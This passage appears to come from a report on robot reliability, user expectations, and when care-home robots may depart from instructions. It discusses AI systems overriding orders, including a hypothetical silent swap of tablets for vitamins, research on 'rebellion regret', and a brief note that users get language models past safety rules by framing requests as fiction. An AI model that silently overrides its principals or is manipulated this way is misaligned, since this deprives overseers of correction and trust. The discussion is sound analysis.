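Even a robot that fails only once in 10,000 deliveries, ten times better than the target, has about a one in four chance of failing this test by making an error during the 3,000 deliveries. If the home allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches that limit.

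The home also has to set the trial's rules in advance. If the maker can extend the trial until the figures look good, a bad robot will sometimes pass. Sequential tests let people stop early without this error, and *Physical AI* describes one that compares two learned controllers in 10 to 50 trials. But deciding which of two controllers is better takes far less evidence than showing that either one fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

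Robotics papers often report 5, 10 or 20 trials per task. According to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 9 out of 10 with anything from 60% to 98%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about a single task. Even then, the margin of error near a 90% success rate is about 6 percentage points either way. Small numbers of trials are reasonable for research, where the question is often whether a new method helps across many tasks, but they are not enough to justify trusting a robot with medicine.

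### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. Robots at work often break this assumption. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated test of factory robots, each job starts from the state the earlier jobs left behind. A misplaced part can spoil several jobs in a row, so counting each job as separate evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. *Physical AI* adds that trials may be correlated because they share equipment or an operator.

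In the care home, failures might depend mostly on the day, for example on whether a corridor light is broken or a new carer leaves the laundry trolley by the lift. The 3,000 deliveries would then be closer to 75 independent trials than to 3,000. Seventy-five days without a failure can rule out only that bad days happen more than about 4% of the time, or roughly once a month. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends counting each whole run as one piece of evidence, or correcting for the dependence within runs.

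Testers can make trials more independent by resetting everything between them, as in *WISE*. But this also removes the mess that builds up during a real shift, which may be what makes the robot fail. Resetting therefore makes the results more exact but less useful for judging how reliable the robot will be during a real shift.

Test results may also stop applying if conditions change after the test. The maker may send an update, the pharmacy may change its labels, or a resident may get a dog. After an update to a learned system, the home should arguably start counting again, since retraining can change behaviour unintentionally. Even without such changes, real use brings rare situations that no test included. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that reliability in use differs fundamentally from strong performance in controlled tests. It cites driverless cars,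 where reliability in rare situations came from many safeguards working together, not simply from more data or one kind of model.

### Success rates on household tasks

Published success rates for learned robots on household tasks vary widely, and most come from the people who built the system. *Beyond Data Scaling* reports that its system averaged 92.5% on short one-armed tasks with familiar objects and 72% on tasks that needed two coordinated arms, with only 10 trials per task. In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported an 83% success rate for π0.5 in its own tests, which resembled the model's training.

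Tasks are harder for robots in unfamiliar homes. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the American company Figure announced in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had not trained. To succeed, a robot had to finish the whole task, which was tidying a living room, folding towels or making a bed. A version without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The improvement is large, but the results are the company's own and the article doesn't give the number of trials. A care-home robot with a 56% success rate would fail on about 18 of its 40 daily deliveries.

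Independent tests are rarer and sometimes find much lower success rates. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an academic benchmark, tested seven models in more than 800 trials of 90 seconds each. ACT, a small model, succeeded in 18% of trials on familiar versions of the tasks and 8% on unfamiliar ones. ACT is not representative of the best current systems, and the 18% figure comes from only 50 trials, nine of which succeeded.

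These percentages cannot be compared directly because the tasks and rules differ, but all are far below 99%, even in the conditions that suit the robots best.

### Records from factories

Robots do better in factories, where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids that load parts for a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Over a year they worked for around 1,000 hours, completed more than 60,000 parts and kept a success rate "above 98 percent", though the article doesn't say who measured it. A rate of 98% over 60,000 attempts would still mean 1,200 failures. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and oil stains and changing light kept disrupting the results.

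Figure's humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has a longer record. According to Market Business News, it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot in 2025, working behind extra barriers and partitions. These are BMW's figures. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot repeated a single operation in a prepared setting. The number of parts shows that the machine kept working, but it is a poor measure of reliability without a count of failures or of the times a worker had to step in.

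Most of the millions of industrial robots provide even less evidence about learned control. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, assessed what autonomous robots can do, it excluded the large majority of deployed industrial robots because they follow scripted routines or a person steers them.

### Driverless taxis

The American company Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five urban areas by the end of June 2026. By its figures, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about 3 crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had about 58.

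The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute of American insurers, separately studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although the researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

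That agreement makes the overall result hard to dismiss, but the result applies to particular conditions. IIHS found a crash rate only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo says that its cities have no notable snow and that its comparison does not adjust for the time of day, which matters because crashes are more frequent late at night. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles studied. They can't be extended to other companies' cars, because those companies do not publish how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

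These figures also measure safety more than reliability. A taxi that stops at a junction and blocks traffic for an hour has failed its passenger without crashing.

### Rare failures and grave ones

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more broadly that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The problem is worse with the rarest and gravest failures, since a single one barely changes an average over millions of miles. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, takes nearly the opposite view. He wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", according to Smart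 Cities Dive.

Adkins is right that an average over many miles is much better evidence than one video for frequent kinds of harm. His advice is less useful for rare harms. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a 30% chance of the same record. Even Waymo's full mileage is too small to isolate fatal crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

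One reply is to weight each failure by its severity. Suppose one robot drops the tablets in 10 of every 1,000 deliveries. Another fails in only 1 of every 1,000, but it fails by giving the tablets to the wrong resident. The second robot is more reliable, at 99.9% against 99%. But if the care home counts a drop as 1 unit of harm and a mix-up as 100, the first robot does 10 units of harm per 1,000 deliveries and the second does 100. Weighting can also improve a robot's score. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that Waymo's cars have less serious types of crashes as well as fewer crashes.

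Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and a maker has an interest in choosing low ones. Setting a fixed limit for each kind of failure avoids some of this problem. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a test that a robot must pass before it is deployed. The robot may miss up to 8% of its grasps and drop up to 3% of objects, but a single collision disqualifies it. The method also produces a weighted score out of 100, but a high score can't offset a collision. Fixed limits seem better for a care home, because prompt deliveries don't compensate for giving a resident an overdose.

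Neither weights nor limits reduce the number of trials needed. After 3,000 deliveries without a mix-up, the home still can't rule out a rate of one mix-up per 1,000 deliveries, or one every 25 days. Testers can find failures sooner by deliberately choosing difficult conditions, such as two residents with similar names and a dim medicine room. *ROBOGATE* concentrates on conditions where the robot succeeds about half the time. However, the failure rate in such a test is not the rate in ordinary use. For the most serious failures, engineers may do better to prove that the robot's program cannot command them.

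Measuring reliability depends on someone recognising the failures. If the robot fills in its own log, a nurse would have to check some of the dishes herself to get an accurate count.

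## Whose expectations count, and what it is to deviate from them

The second demand on a robot is that it keep to what its users may rightly expect. A robot that completes every delivery still violates this demand if it spends a minute in the wrong bedroom on the way. Before engineers can check whether a robot meets the demand, they have to decide whose expectations count, and what kind of expectation.

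Kelp and Simion distinguish predictive expectations, which are what a person believes will happen, from normative expectations, which are what she is entitled to. A robot can deviate from one without deviating from the other. Suppose the robot drops the dish about once in ten trips, and the nurse has learned to keep spare tablets ready. When it drops the dish tonight, she isn't surprised, but the resident was still owed her tablets, however little the staff expect of the robot. On another evening the robot's camera picks up that the resident's hands are shaking, and it brings a straw with the water. Nobody predicted this, but it gives nobody grounds for complaint.

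The demand that a robot not deviate from expectations has to concern what people are entitled to expect of it, not what they predict it will do. If it concerned predictions, a maker could meet it by building a robot that was consistently bad, and a robot that improved would be at fault. Ordinary complaints also seem to concern entitlements. Haring (2023) writes in *On Robot Acceptance and Trust* that people react badly when a robot does not perform "as it should have performed".

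Predictions still matter, partly because surprises can hurt people. A resident who wrongly expects the robot to turn left may step into its path. A prediction can also become an entitlement. If the robot has come at eight every evening for a year, the resident may time her pain relief by it. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks, but this gave them no claim on him. The resident has a better case if the care home knows she relies on the robot's timing and has let her do so. Moving the round to ten without telling her would then wrong her, even though nobody promised that the robot would come at eight.

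### Users, owners, bystanders and makers

The people around the robot expect different things of it. The manager wants quick deliveries, one resident wants it not to open her door, and the maker expects it to do what the manual describes. Averaging their views wouldn't produce a fair standard, because nine residents who don't mind a robot in their bedrooms can't waive a tenth resident's privacy.

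People are entitled to expect some things of a robot because of what its maker and the care home have told them, and others because of its role. Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, argue that the more specific a robot's role is, such as nurse's assistant, the more the norms of that role influence how people behave towards it. Carers knock before they enter, so residents may reasonably expect a robot that takes over a carer's round to do the same. Other entitlements hold against everyone, such as a bystander's claim to privacy in her own room, which does not depend on her having signed or read anything.

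This limits what owners and makers can decide. The care home can choose what the robot delivers and when, but it can't waive the neighbour's privacy for her. The maker can choose to promise its buyers very little, but a line in the manual about "occasional entry to adjacent rooms" doesn't bind the neighbour.

Some conflicts remain. A resident who leaves her tablets in the dish may not want the nurse to know, while the nurse needs an accurate report because she is responsible for the medication. The home can deal with this by telling residents in advance that the robot reports what is left in the dish. The resident may dislike the rule, but she can no longer say the robot departed from what she was entitled to expect. Advance notice is enough here because the nurse has a good reason to want the information. It wouldn't be enough to justify reports on who visits the resident.

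### Robots that look more capable than they are

People also form expectations that nobody has put into words. Malle and colleagues trace many of these to a robot's looks and speech. Someone who follows another person's gaze usually attends to the same thing and understands why it matters. People draw the same conclusion about a robot whose eyes follow a gaze, though a simple program can make them do so without any understanding. People also assume that a robot with an advanced skill must have the basic ones. But a robot that asks "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to process the answer, and a robot that can tutor a child may not detect that the child is choking.

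According to research that Malle and colleagues review, people who see a torso, arms and fingers tend to credit a robot with abilities such as perceiving, learning and communicating. Eyelashes, skin and clothing lead them to credit it with feelings, and even with the ability to tell right from wrong. A maker that gives the care-home robot a soft face and a tunic may therefore lead residents to expect it to have a conscience, although only its appearance has changed.

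Robots' speech has improved a great deal since 2020. A robot with a large language model can now give a sensible answer when a resident asks how it is. This closes one gap between what people expect and what the robot can do, but it may widen another, because fluent conversation is no evidence that the robot could recognise a stroke. Mazzola and colleagues expect first-hand experience to bring people's expectations closer to what a robot can do, and warn that too much information can overwhelm them. Neither work measures how long a robot's face or voice continues to mislead someone who lives with it.

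A designer can meet such an expectation or correct it, and Malle and colleagues describe both routes. Making robots as capable as they look has been slow. Correcting people is also hard, because buyers don't read manuals, and a briefing may not outweigh the effect of eyes, movement and a voice. In one study they cite, researchers showed children the mechanical side of a robot, but the children still treated it as socially as other children did. It may work better for the robot to say that it is unable or forbidden to do something when the matter comes up, though this can interrupt the task or make people suspect a fault.

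Another option is to avoid raising the expectation. Malle and colleagues borrow the term "honest design" from the German designer Dieter Rams, who held that design should not make a product seem more powerful or valuable than it is. Suppose the maker has the robot ask each resident how she is feeling, because it sounds friendly. One evening a resident answers that her chest hurts. The robot wishes her goodnight and leaves, and the staff never hear about it. She had good reason to think she had told someone, even though nothing in the manual stated that the robot would pass on such remarks. Because the maker gave the robot that question, the maker should either have the answers sent to the nurse or remove the question. A warning in the manual would not fulfil this duty, because residents never see the manual.

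Makers have a weaker duty towards expectations they did not create. Someone who has watched many films may think the robot can perform surgery, but the maker does not have to give it that ability. If the maker can foresee that people will get hurt by acting on such a belief, though, it should try to correct the belief.

### Motion that people can read

Many expectations concern only the next few seconds. A nurse who has sent the robot to room 12 wants it to take the path she expects, so she can keep out of its way. A resident standing in her doorway doesn't know where the robot is going and wants to tell whether it is coming to her.

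*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if she knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. A person writes her diary in her usual scrawl, as her friends would expect, but she writes more carefully when other people have to read what she writes.

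Their mathematics starts from the assumption that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path ξ has a cost C[ξ], such as its length, and the predictability score is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path scores highest. For legibility, they model an observer who has seen the start of a path and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

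P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved. The other term on the right-hand side falls exponentially as the robot's movement so far becomes a bigger detour on the way to G.

A small example shows why the two properties conflict. Suppose doors A and B face each other at the end of a corridor, the robot is going to A, and the shortest route to either door starts straight down the middle. After the robot has followed that route for a few metres, the resident at door B can only put the chance that it is coming to her at 50%. Swinging towards A's side early on might add 0.2 units to a trip to A and 1.2 to a trip to B. If we count only the shortest way to finish each trip, the odds in favour of A are then e^(1.2 − 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1, so the resident can be 73% sure that the robot isn't coming to her. But the extra 0.2 units lower the path's predictability score by 18%, and the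 nurse who already knew the destination sees a slightly odd swerve.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moving to one of two targets. On a seven-point scale, people rated the direct movements an average of 0.8 points closer to what they had expected than the exaggerated ones. Other participants identified the target sooner when the movement was exaggerated. Both effects were small, and with HERB the direct reach matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one.

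To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. These answers hint that people's beliefs about a robot's abilities shape how they expect it to move, though five people are too few to be sure. If so, a robot that moved as one resident expected could surprise another.

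Too much exaggeration confuses people, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limit how far a movement may depart from the expected one. In their later tests, legibility rose with exaggeration at first and then levelled off. With the most extreme movement, people were less confident about the target and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither target. Similarly, if a care-home robot stayed very far from door B, it might look lost.

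### Plans that people would expect

An observer may understand every movement and still wonder why the robot chose that route. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. A planning robot works from a model, which lists the facts about its surroundings, the actions it can take, what each action requires and changes, what each costs, and the goal. The user has her own idea of this model, which may be wrong. If she expects the robot to choose the cheapest plan, its deviation is

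deviation = cost of the robot's plan in her model − cost of the cheapest plan in her model

Suppose the nurse thinks the short corridor has a cost of 10 and the long one a cost of 14. The robot's model includes a locked door that hers does not, which raises the cost of the short corridor to 30, so the robot takes the long one.

| Model | Short corridor | Long corridor | Deviation of the long route |
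|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's, at first | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Robot's | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Nurse's, after "The door is locked" | 30 | 14 | 0 |

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out two ways to deal with a deviation: the robot can change its plan to suit the user's model, or it can correct her model. Taking the short corridor would please the nurse at first but add 16 units to the robot's cost. A planner can weigh the two by adding the deviation, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the robot's own cost. The long route then scores 14 + 4*w* and the short one 30, so the robot would follow the nurse's mistaken expectation only if *w* were above 4. Correcting her model by telling her about the door is clearly better.

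The word "predictable" has a narrower meaning in this literature. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan as predictable if the observer can tell how the robot will continue. If two routes both cost 14 and the nurse considers both sensible, either is explicable, but she can't predict which one the robot will take. If the robot turns into a passage with only one exit, she can predict the rest of its trip even if she can't see why it went there.

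### Explanations as corrections

On this approach, the best explanation is the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. The nurse may be wrong about many other things, such as the speed of the lift. Listing every difference between the models would also remove the deviation, but she might miss the one fact she needs. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan would leave out the lock, because that plan never goes near the door.

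Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects three actions when Fetch moves a block: pick it up, drive, put it down. Fetch takes four, so if each action counts as 1, the deviation is 1. Telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm removes the deviation.

A minimal explanation may stop working when the user learns more, though. Suppose she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan now seems to lack a step. Fetch could have told her instead that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. That explanation is longer, but nothing else she learns about Fetch's model can invalidate it.

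In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans in this way. Volunteers played the robot in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Each saw the true map and a teammate's faulty one, which showed rubble in the wrong places. For each of 12 plans, they marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. Twelve volunteers had no further instructions and mostly marked every difference. Another ten, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people could be brief but generally weren't unless asked, perhaps because the maps had few differences to mark. Both groups were surer that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

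Users don't always want the shortest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that several explanations can be equally short and that users value them differently. If the short corridor had both a locked fire door and a wet floor that the robot must avoid, telling a nurse about either one might remove the deviation, but the nurse would much rather hear about the door. Explanations also take effort to follow, as *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) points out, and a nurse with 40 deliveries a day won't want a message about each one.

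The method also makes strong assumptions. It treats the user as a perfect planner, which Sreedharan and colleagues admit is not necessarily true, and the robot needs at least an approximate model of what she believes. Researchers have tried to learn such models from many people's feedback, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that these will fit an individual user. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the user's questions into extra constraints on the planning problem. The nurse could ask why the robot didn't use the short corridor, and the planner would find the best plan that does. She would see the cost of 30 without the robot having to guess what she believed.

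Both approaches need a robot with an explicit model. A vision-language-action model has no list of doors and costs to compare with the nurse's. It might output "The door is locked", but nobody could check in the same way whether that was the reason for its route.

### Predictable wrongs

Even when all the assumptions hold, deviation measures only how far the robot departs from predictions, not whether it respects what people are entitled to. Suppose the robot regularly cuts through room 9, someone's bedroom, and the nurse knows it. In her model this is the best route, so the deviation is 0, although the woman in room 9 is entitled to have the robot stay out. Yet the straw counts as a deviation because it adds an unexpected errand. Explanations have the same limitation. Telling a puzzled nurse that the way through room 9 is shorter could reduce the deviation from her expectations to 0, but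 it would not give the robot any right to be in the room.

An explanation also brings the user's model closer to the robot's model, which may be wrong. If a camera error leads the robot to classify an open door as locked, the explanation "The door is locked" removes the deviation as well as a true one would. The nurse then understands the robot's choice but has a false belief about the door.

Engineers could try to build entitlements into the measure. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that in homes and factories, where people often have clear expectations about how to do a task, engineers can construct the user's model from the relevant norms or protocols. But a planner that adds deviation to cost will still trade one for the other. Suppose the short corridor is still locked and the route through the bedroom, room 9, costs the robot 5. To discourage that route, the engineers set its cost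 in the user's model to 20, while the long corridor costs 14. The deviation is then 20 − 14 = 6. With equal weights, the bedroom route scores 5 + 6 = 11 and the long corridor scores 14, so the robot goes through the bedroom.

Entering the route at 200 would prevent this, but then the woman's privacy would depend on someone choosing a number large enough to outweigh every possible saving. It is safer to first exclude the plans that breach an entitlement, then use deviation only to choose among the rest.

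## When a trustworthy robot should depart from its instructions

A person who gives a robot an order is normally entitled to expect the robot to carry it out. But suppose a resident forgets that she took her evening tablets at eight, and at nine asks the robot to bring them. An obedient robot would bring her a second dose, completing its task and doing just what she expected, but it wouldn't deserve her trust.

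### What people say, mean and need

The literal instruction can differ from what the speaker meant, from what is good for her, and from what the robot owes other people. Any two of these four can conflict:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Literal instruction and meaning | After dinner a resident says "Clear everything off the table". She doesn't mean her glasses. |
| Literal instruction and her good | She says "Don't come in before morning", then falls out of bed at three. |
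| Literal instruction and other people | She says "Come straight here", and the straight route crosses someone's bedroom. |
| Meaning and her good | She asks for a second dose and means it. |
| Meaning and other people | She asks which tablets her neighbour takes. |
| Her good and other people | She needs pain relief soon, but on the way the robot finds a man who has collapsed. |

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, distinguish understanding a request from accepting it. "Could you deliver the package?" is literally a question about ability, but a listener who knows it's a request can still refuse. A robot may also misinterpret a request. Quartey describes LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects, so that a person can inspect the robot's interpretation.

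Departing from instructions for the resident's own good is harder to justify, because adults may choose things that are bad for them. If a resident with diabetes knows the risk and asks for cake, the robot has little more right to refuse than a waiter has. The resident who asks for a second dose is different because she is acting on a false belief, and she would probably withdraw the request if someone reminded her of the first. The robot should therefore remind her and, if she still wants the tablets, call the nurse, who is responsible for the medication.

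### For and against strict obedience

Strict obedience makes a robot easier to predict, since the nurse only has to know what she ordered. It also keeps responsibility clear. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues for robots that sometimes override people, but accepts that this makes it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Robots may also have poor judgement. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) records a seminar at which the roboticist Raja Chatila denied that machines can make ethical decisions, because ethical discernment is not merely computation. The philosopher Andreas Matthias there distinguished trust in a process, which certification can support, from trust that a robot's values match the user's, which certification can't provide. A robot that decides what is good for people seems to need both kinds of trust, while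 one that only obeys needs just the first.

Mirsky notes that people could also override a robot's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey, much as users already get language models past their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. For example, a visitor might persuade the care-home robot that a resident's welfare requires it to open the medicine cupboard.

The main argument against strict obedience is that people give mistaken and harmful orders. Mirsky's standard example is the guide dog, which trainers teach to refuse an order to walk in front of a car its handler can't see. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, consider it critical that robots can reject orders that might break moral norms and harm people. Knowing who is responsible does little to help a resident who has had two doses, particularly if she is the one responsible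 and has dementia. Strict obedience also doesn't determine what the robot should do when the nurse and the resident give opposite orders.

Chatila's objection allows some kinds of refusal. Thomas Powers, another philosopher at the seminar, proposed a "coded ethics", in which engineers build accepted moral rules for particular situations into a machine. To follow the rule "never deliver the same dose twice", a robot needs an accurate record of deliveries but no ethical discernment.

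### Conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. For the evening tablets, they come to this:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to deliver tablets.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to, with a working gripper and enough charge.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now, without abandoning something more urgent.
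4. **Social role and obligation:** the speaker's role entitles her to give this order.
5. **Permissibility:** delivering the tablets breaks no moral or other norm.

Robots had long been able to give excuses of the first two kinds. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system to cover all five, and they wrote the last two into a rule:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone ⇒ adopt X as a goal

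Their example of a norm is that any agent may decline an action that could harm someone, including the robot. They demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a drop. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and explained why. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that such a robot reverses the second and third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank obedience above self-preservation.

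The robot's ability to change its answer when it gets new information is useful. But the Nao took the person's word without checking, and a resident could just as easily tell the care-home robot that the nurse had approved a second dose. The condition about roles could prevent this. Briggs and Scheutz reserve some goals for an "administrator", and the home could similarly require the nurse herself to approve extra doses. Their work was a proof of concept that drew its explanations from handwritten cases, and they did not test it with users.

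Checking orders one at a time can also miss a harmful plan. Suppose a resident asks the robot every evening to put her tablets in a drawer. Each order seems harmless, but after a month the drawer could hold a dangerous quantity. Mirsky describes a five-step model for such cases. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping the person safe. It interprets her immediate request, infers the plan behind it, and checks the plan against both the request and the standing objectives. If they conflict, it mediates by asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the order. Inferring the plan is the weak step, because the resident may just keep her tablets in the drawer and take them at bedtime.

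### The obedience model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculated what a person gives up if her robot always obeys. In their model, the robot's aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which she knows and the robot doesn't. At each step she orders an action, and the robot carries it out or chooses another. Every action *a* has features φ(*a*), such as its speed, and her preferences are weights θ on those features:

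value(*a*) = θ · φ(*a*)

She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake:

P(she orders *a*) ∝ exp(value(*a*) / β)

If β is close to 0, she nearly always orders the best action. If it is very large, her orders are almost random. The robot uses her past orders to estimate θ, then takes the action with the highest estimated value. What she gains from this is

Δ = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

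A robot that always obeys has a Δ of 0. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if she makes mistakes. A single order may be a slip, but the robot can learn what she wants from many orders together. If she has asked for room-temperature water on 200 evenings and then asks for boiling water, she has probably misspoken. A person who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot in the end, although it learns more slowly from her orders.

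The gain can disappear if the model leaves out something the resident cares about. Suppose the model includes speed but not noise, and one night she tells the robot to take the long corridor because her neighbour is ill and asleep. The robot has inferred from her earlier orders that she wants things quickly, so it treats this one as a mistake and rattles past the neighbour's door. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed, turning the "autonomy advantage" into what they call "rebellion regret". Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but people still gained when it departed from orders.

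Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether any set of preferences in its model could explain each order. If too many orders can't be explained, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

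These experiments used only simulated people, and each decision was independent of the next. The model also includes only one person's preferences. The neighbour's sleep counts only if the resident cares about it, and a second dose counts as good if she really prefers it.

### When the person and the robot disagree

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the robot's accuracy. Suppose the question is whether a dose is due, the person is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so

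P(person is right, given that they disagree) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

For a person who is right 90% of the time, 1,000 such choices would turn out as follows:

| | Robot right 80% of the time | Robot right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 260 | 140 |
| Share in which the person is right | 69% | 32% |
| Mistakes if the person always decides | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes if the robot always decides | 200 | 50 |
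| Mistakes if someone settles each disagreement correctly | 20 | 5 |

Suppose the maker measured 95% accuracy in its laboratory and set the robot to override people, but in the care home the robot is right only 80% of the time. It should have obeyed, because overriding people doubles the number of mistakes from 100 to 200 in every 1,000 choices. More disagreement than expected is a warning sign. If the robot disagrees with people in 26% of choices when its designers expected 14%, either the robot or the people are probably less accurate than the designers thought.

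The last row of the table supports a middle course between obeying and overriding, in which the robot raises each disagreement with a nurse who can check the chart. Even the less accurate robot then cuts the mistakes from 100 to 20, though it has to ask 260 questions. If the robot and the person rely on the same faulty record, they will agree on the wrong answer and the robot will not ask. Poor judgement is therefore a good reason to stop a robot from acting on its objections, but not from raising them.

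The robot should also consider how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the less accurate robot objects that the resident has already had her dose, and there is a 69% chance that she is right and has not. If a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a double dose does 100, waiting does 0.69 units of harm on average and giving her the tablets does about 31. The robot should wait for the nurse, even though the resident is probably right.

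### Silent departure, notice and refusal

When the resident asks for the second dose, the robot could make a silent departure by bringing vitamin pills in the usual dish without telling her. It could depart with notice by bringing only the water and telling her that it left out the tablets because she had them at eight. Or it could refuse, bring nothing and tell her why.

A trustworthy robot should almost never depart from its instructions silently. If it does, the person goes on acting as though it had obeyed, and a nurse might chart a dose that nobody received. She also loses the chance to correct the robot if it is wrong. One of Mirsky's examples of useful disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This seems a poor example, because the user may have had a legal reason for the wording and might sign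 the document without noticing the change. A robot doesn't have to announce that it has left someone's glasses on the table, since that is what she meant. In an emergency, it can stop first and explain afterwards.

A robot can depart from its instructions and still be trustworthy if it tells the person and they can still object or undo what it has done. If the robot throws away a care home resident's cigarettes, telling her about it doesn't make the act acceptable. Refusing an order usually leaves her more options, since she can ask someone else, but it can also do harm if she needs pain relief and nobody else is near. The home should tell residents in advance which orders the robot won't carry out, just as it should tell them about the rule on reporting leftover tablets.

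People seem to tolerate refusals better when they hear a reason. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. Among players told only that it was busy, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale and recovered to 6.21 by the end. Among those told about the evacuation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89.

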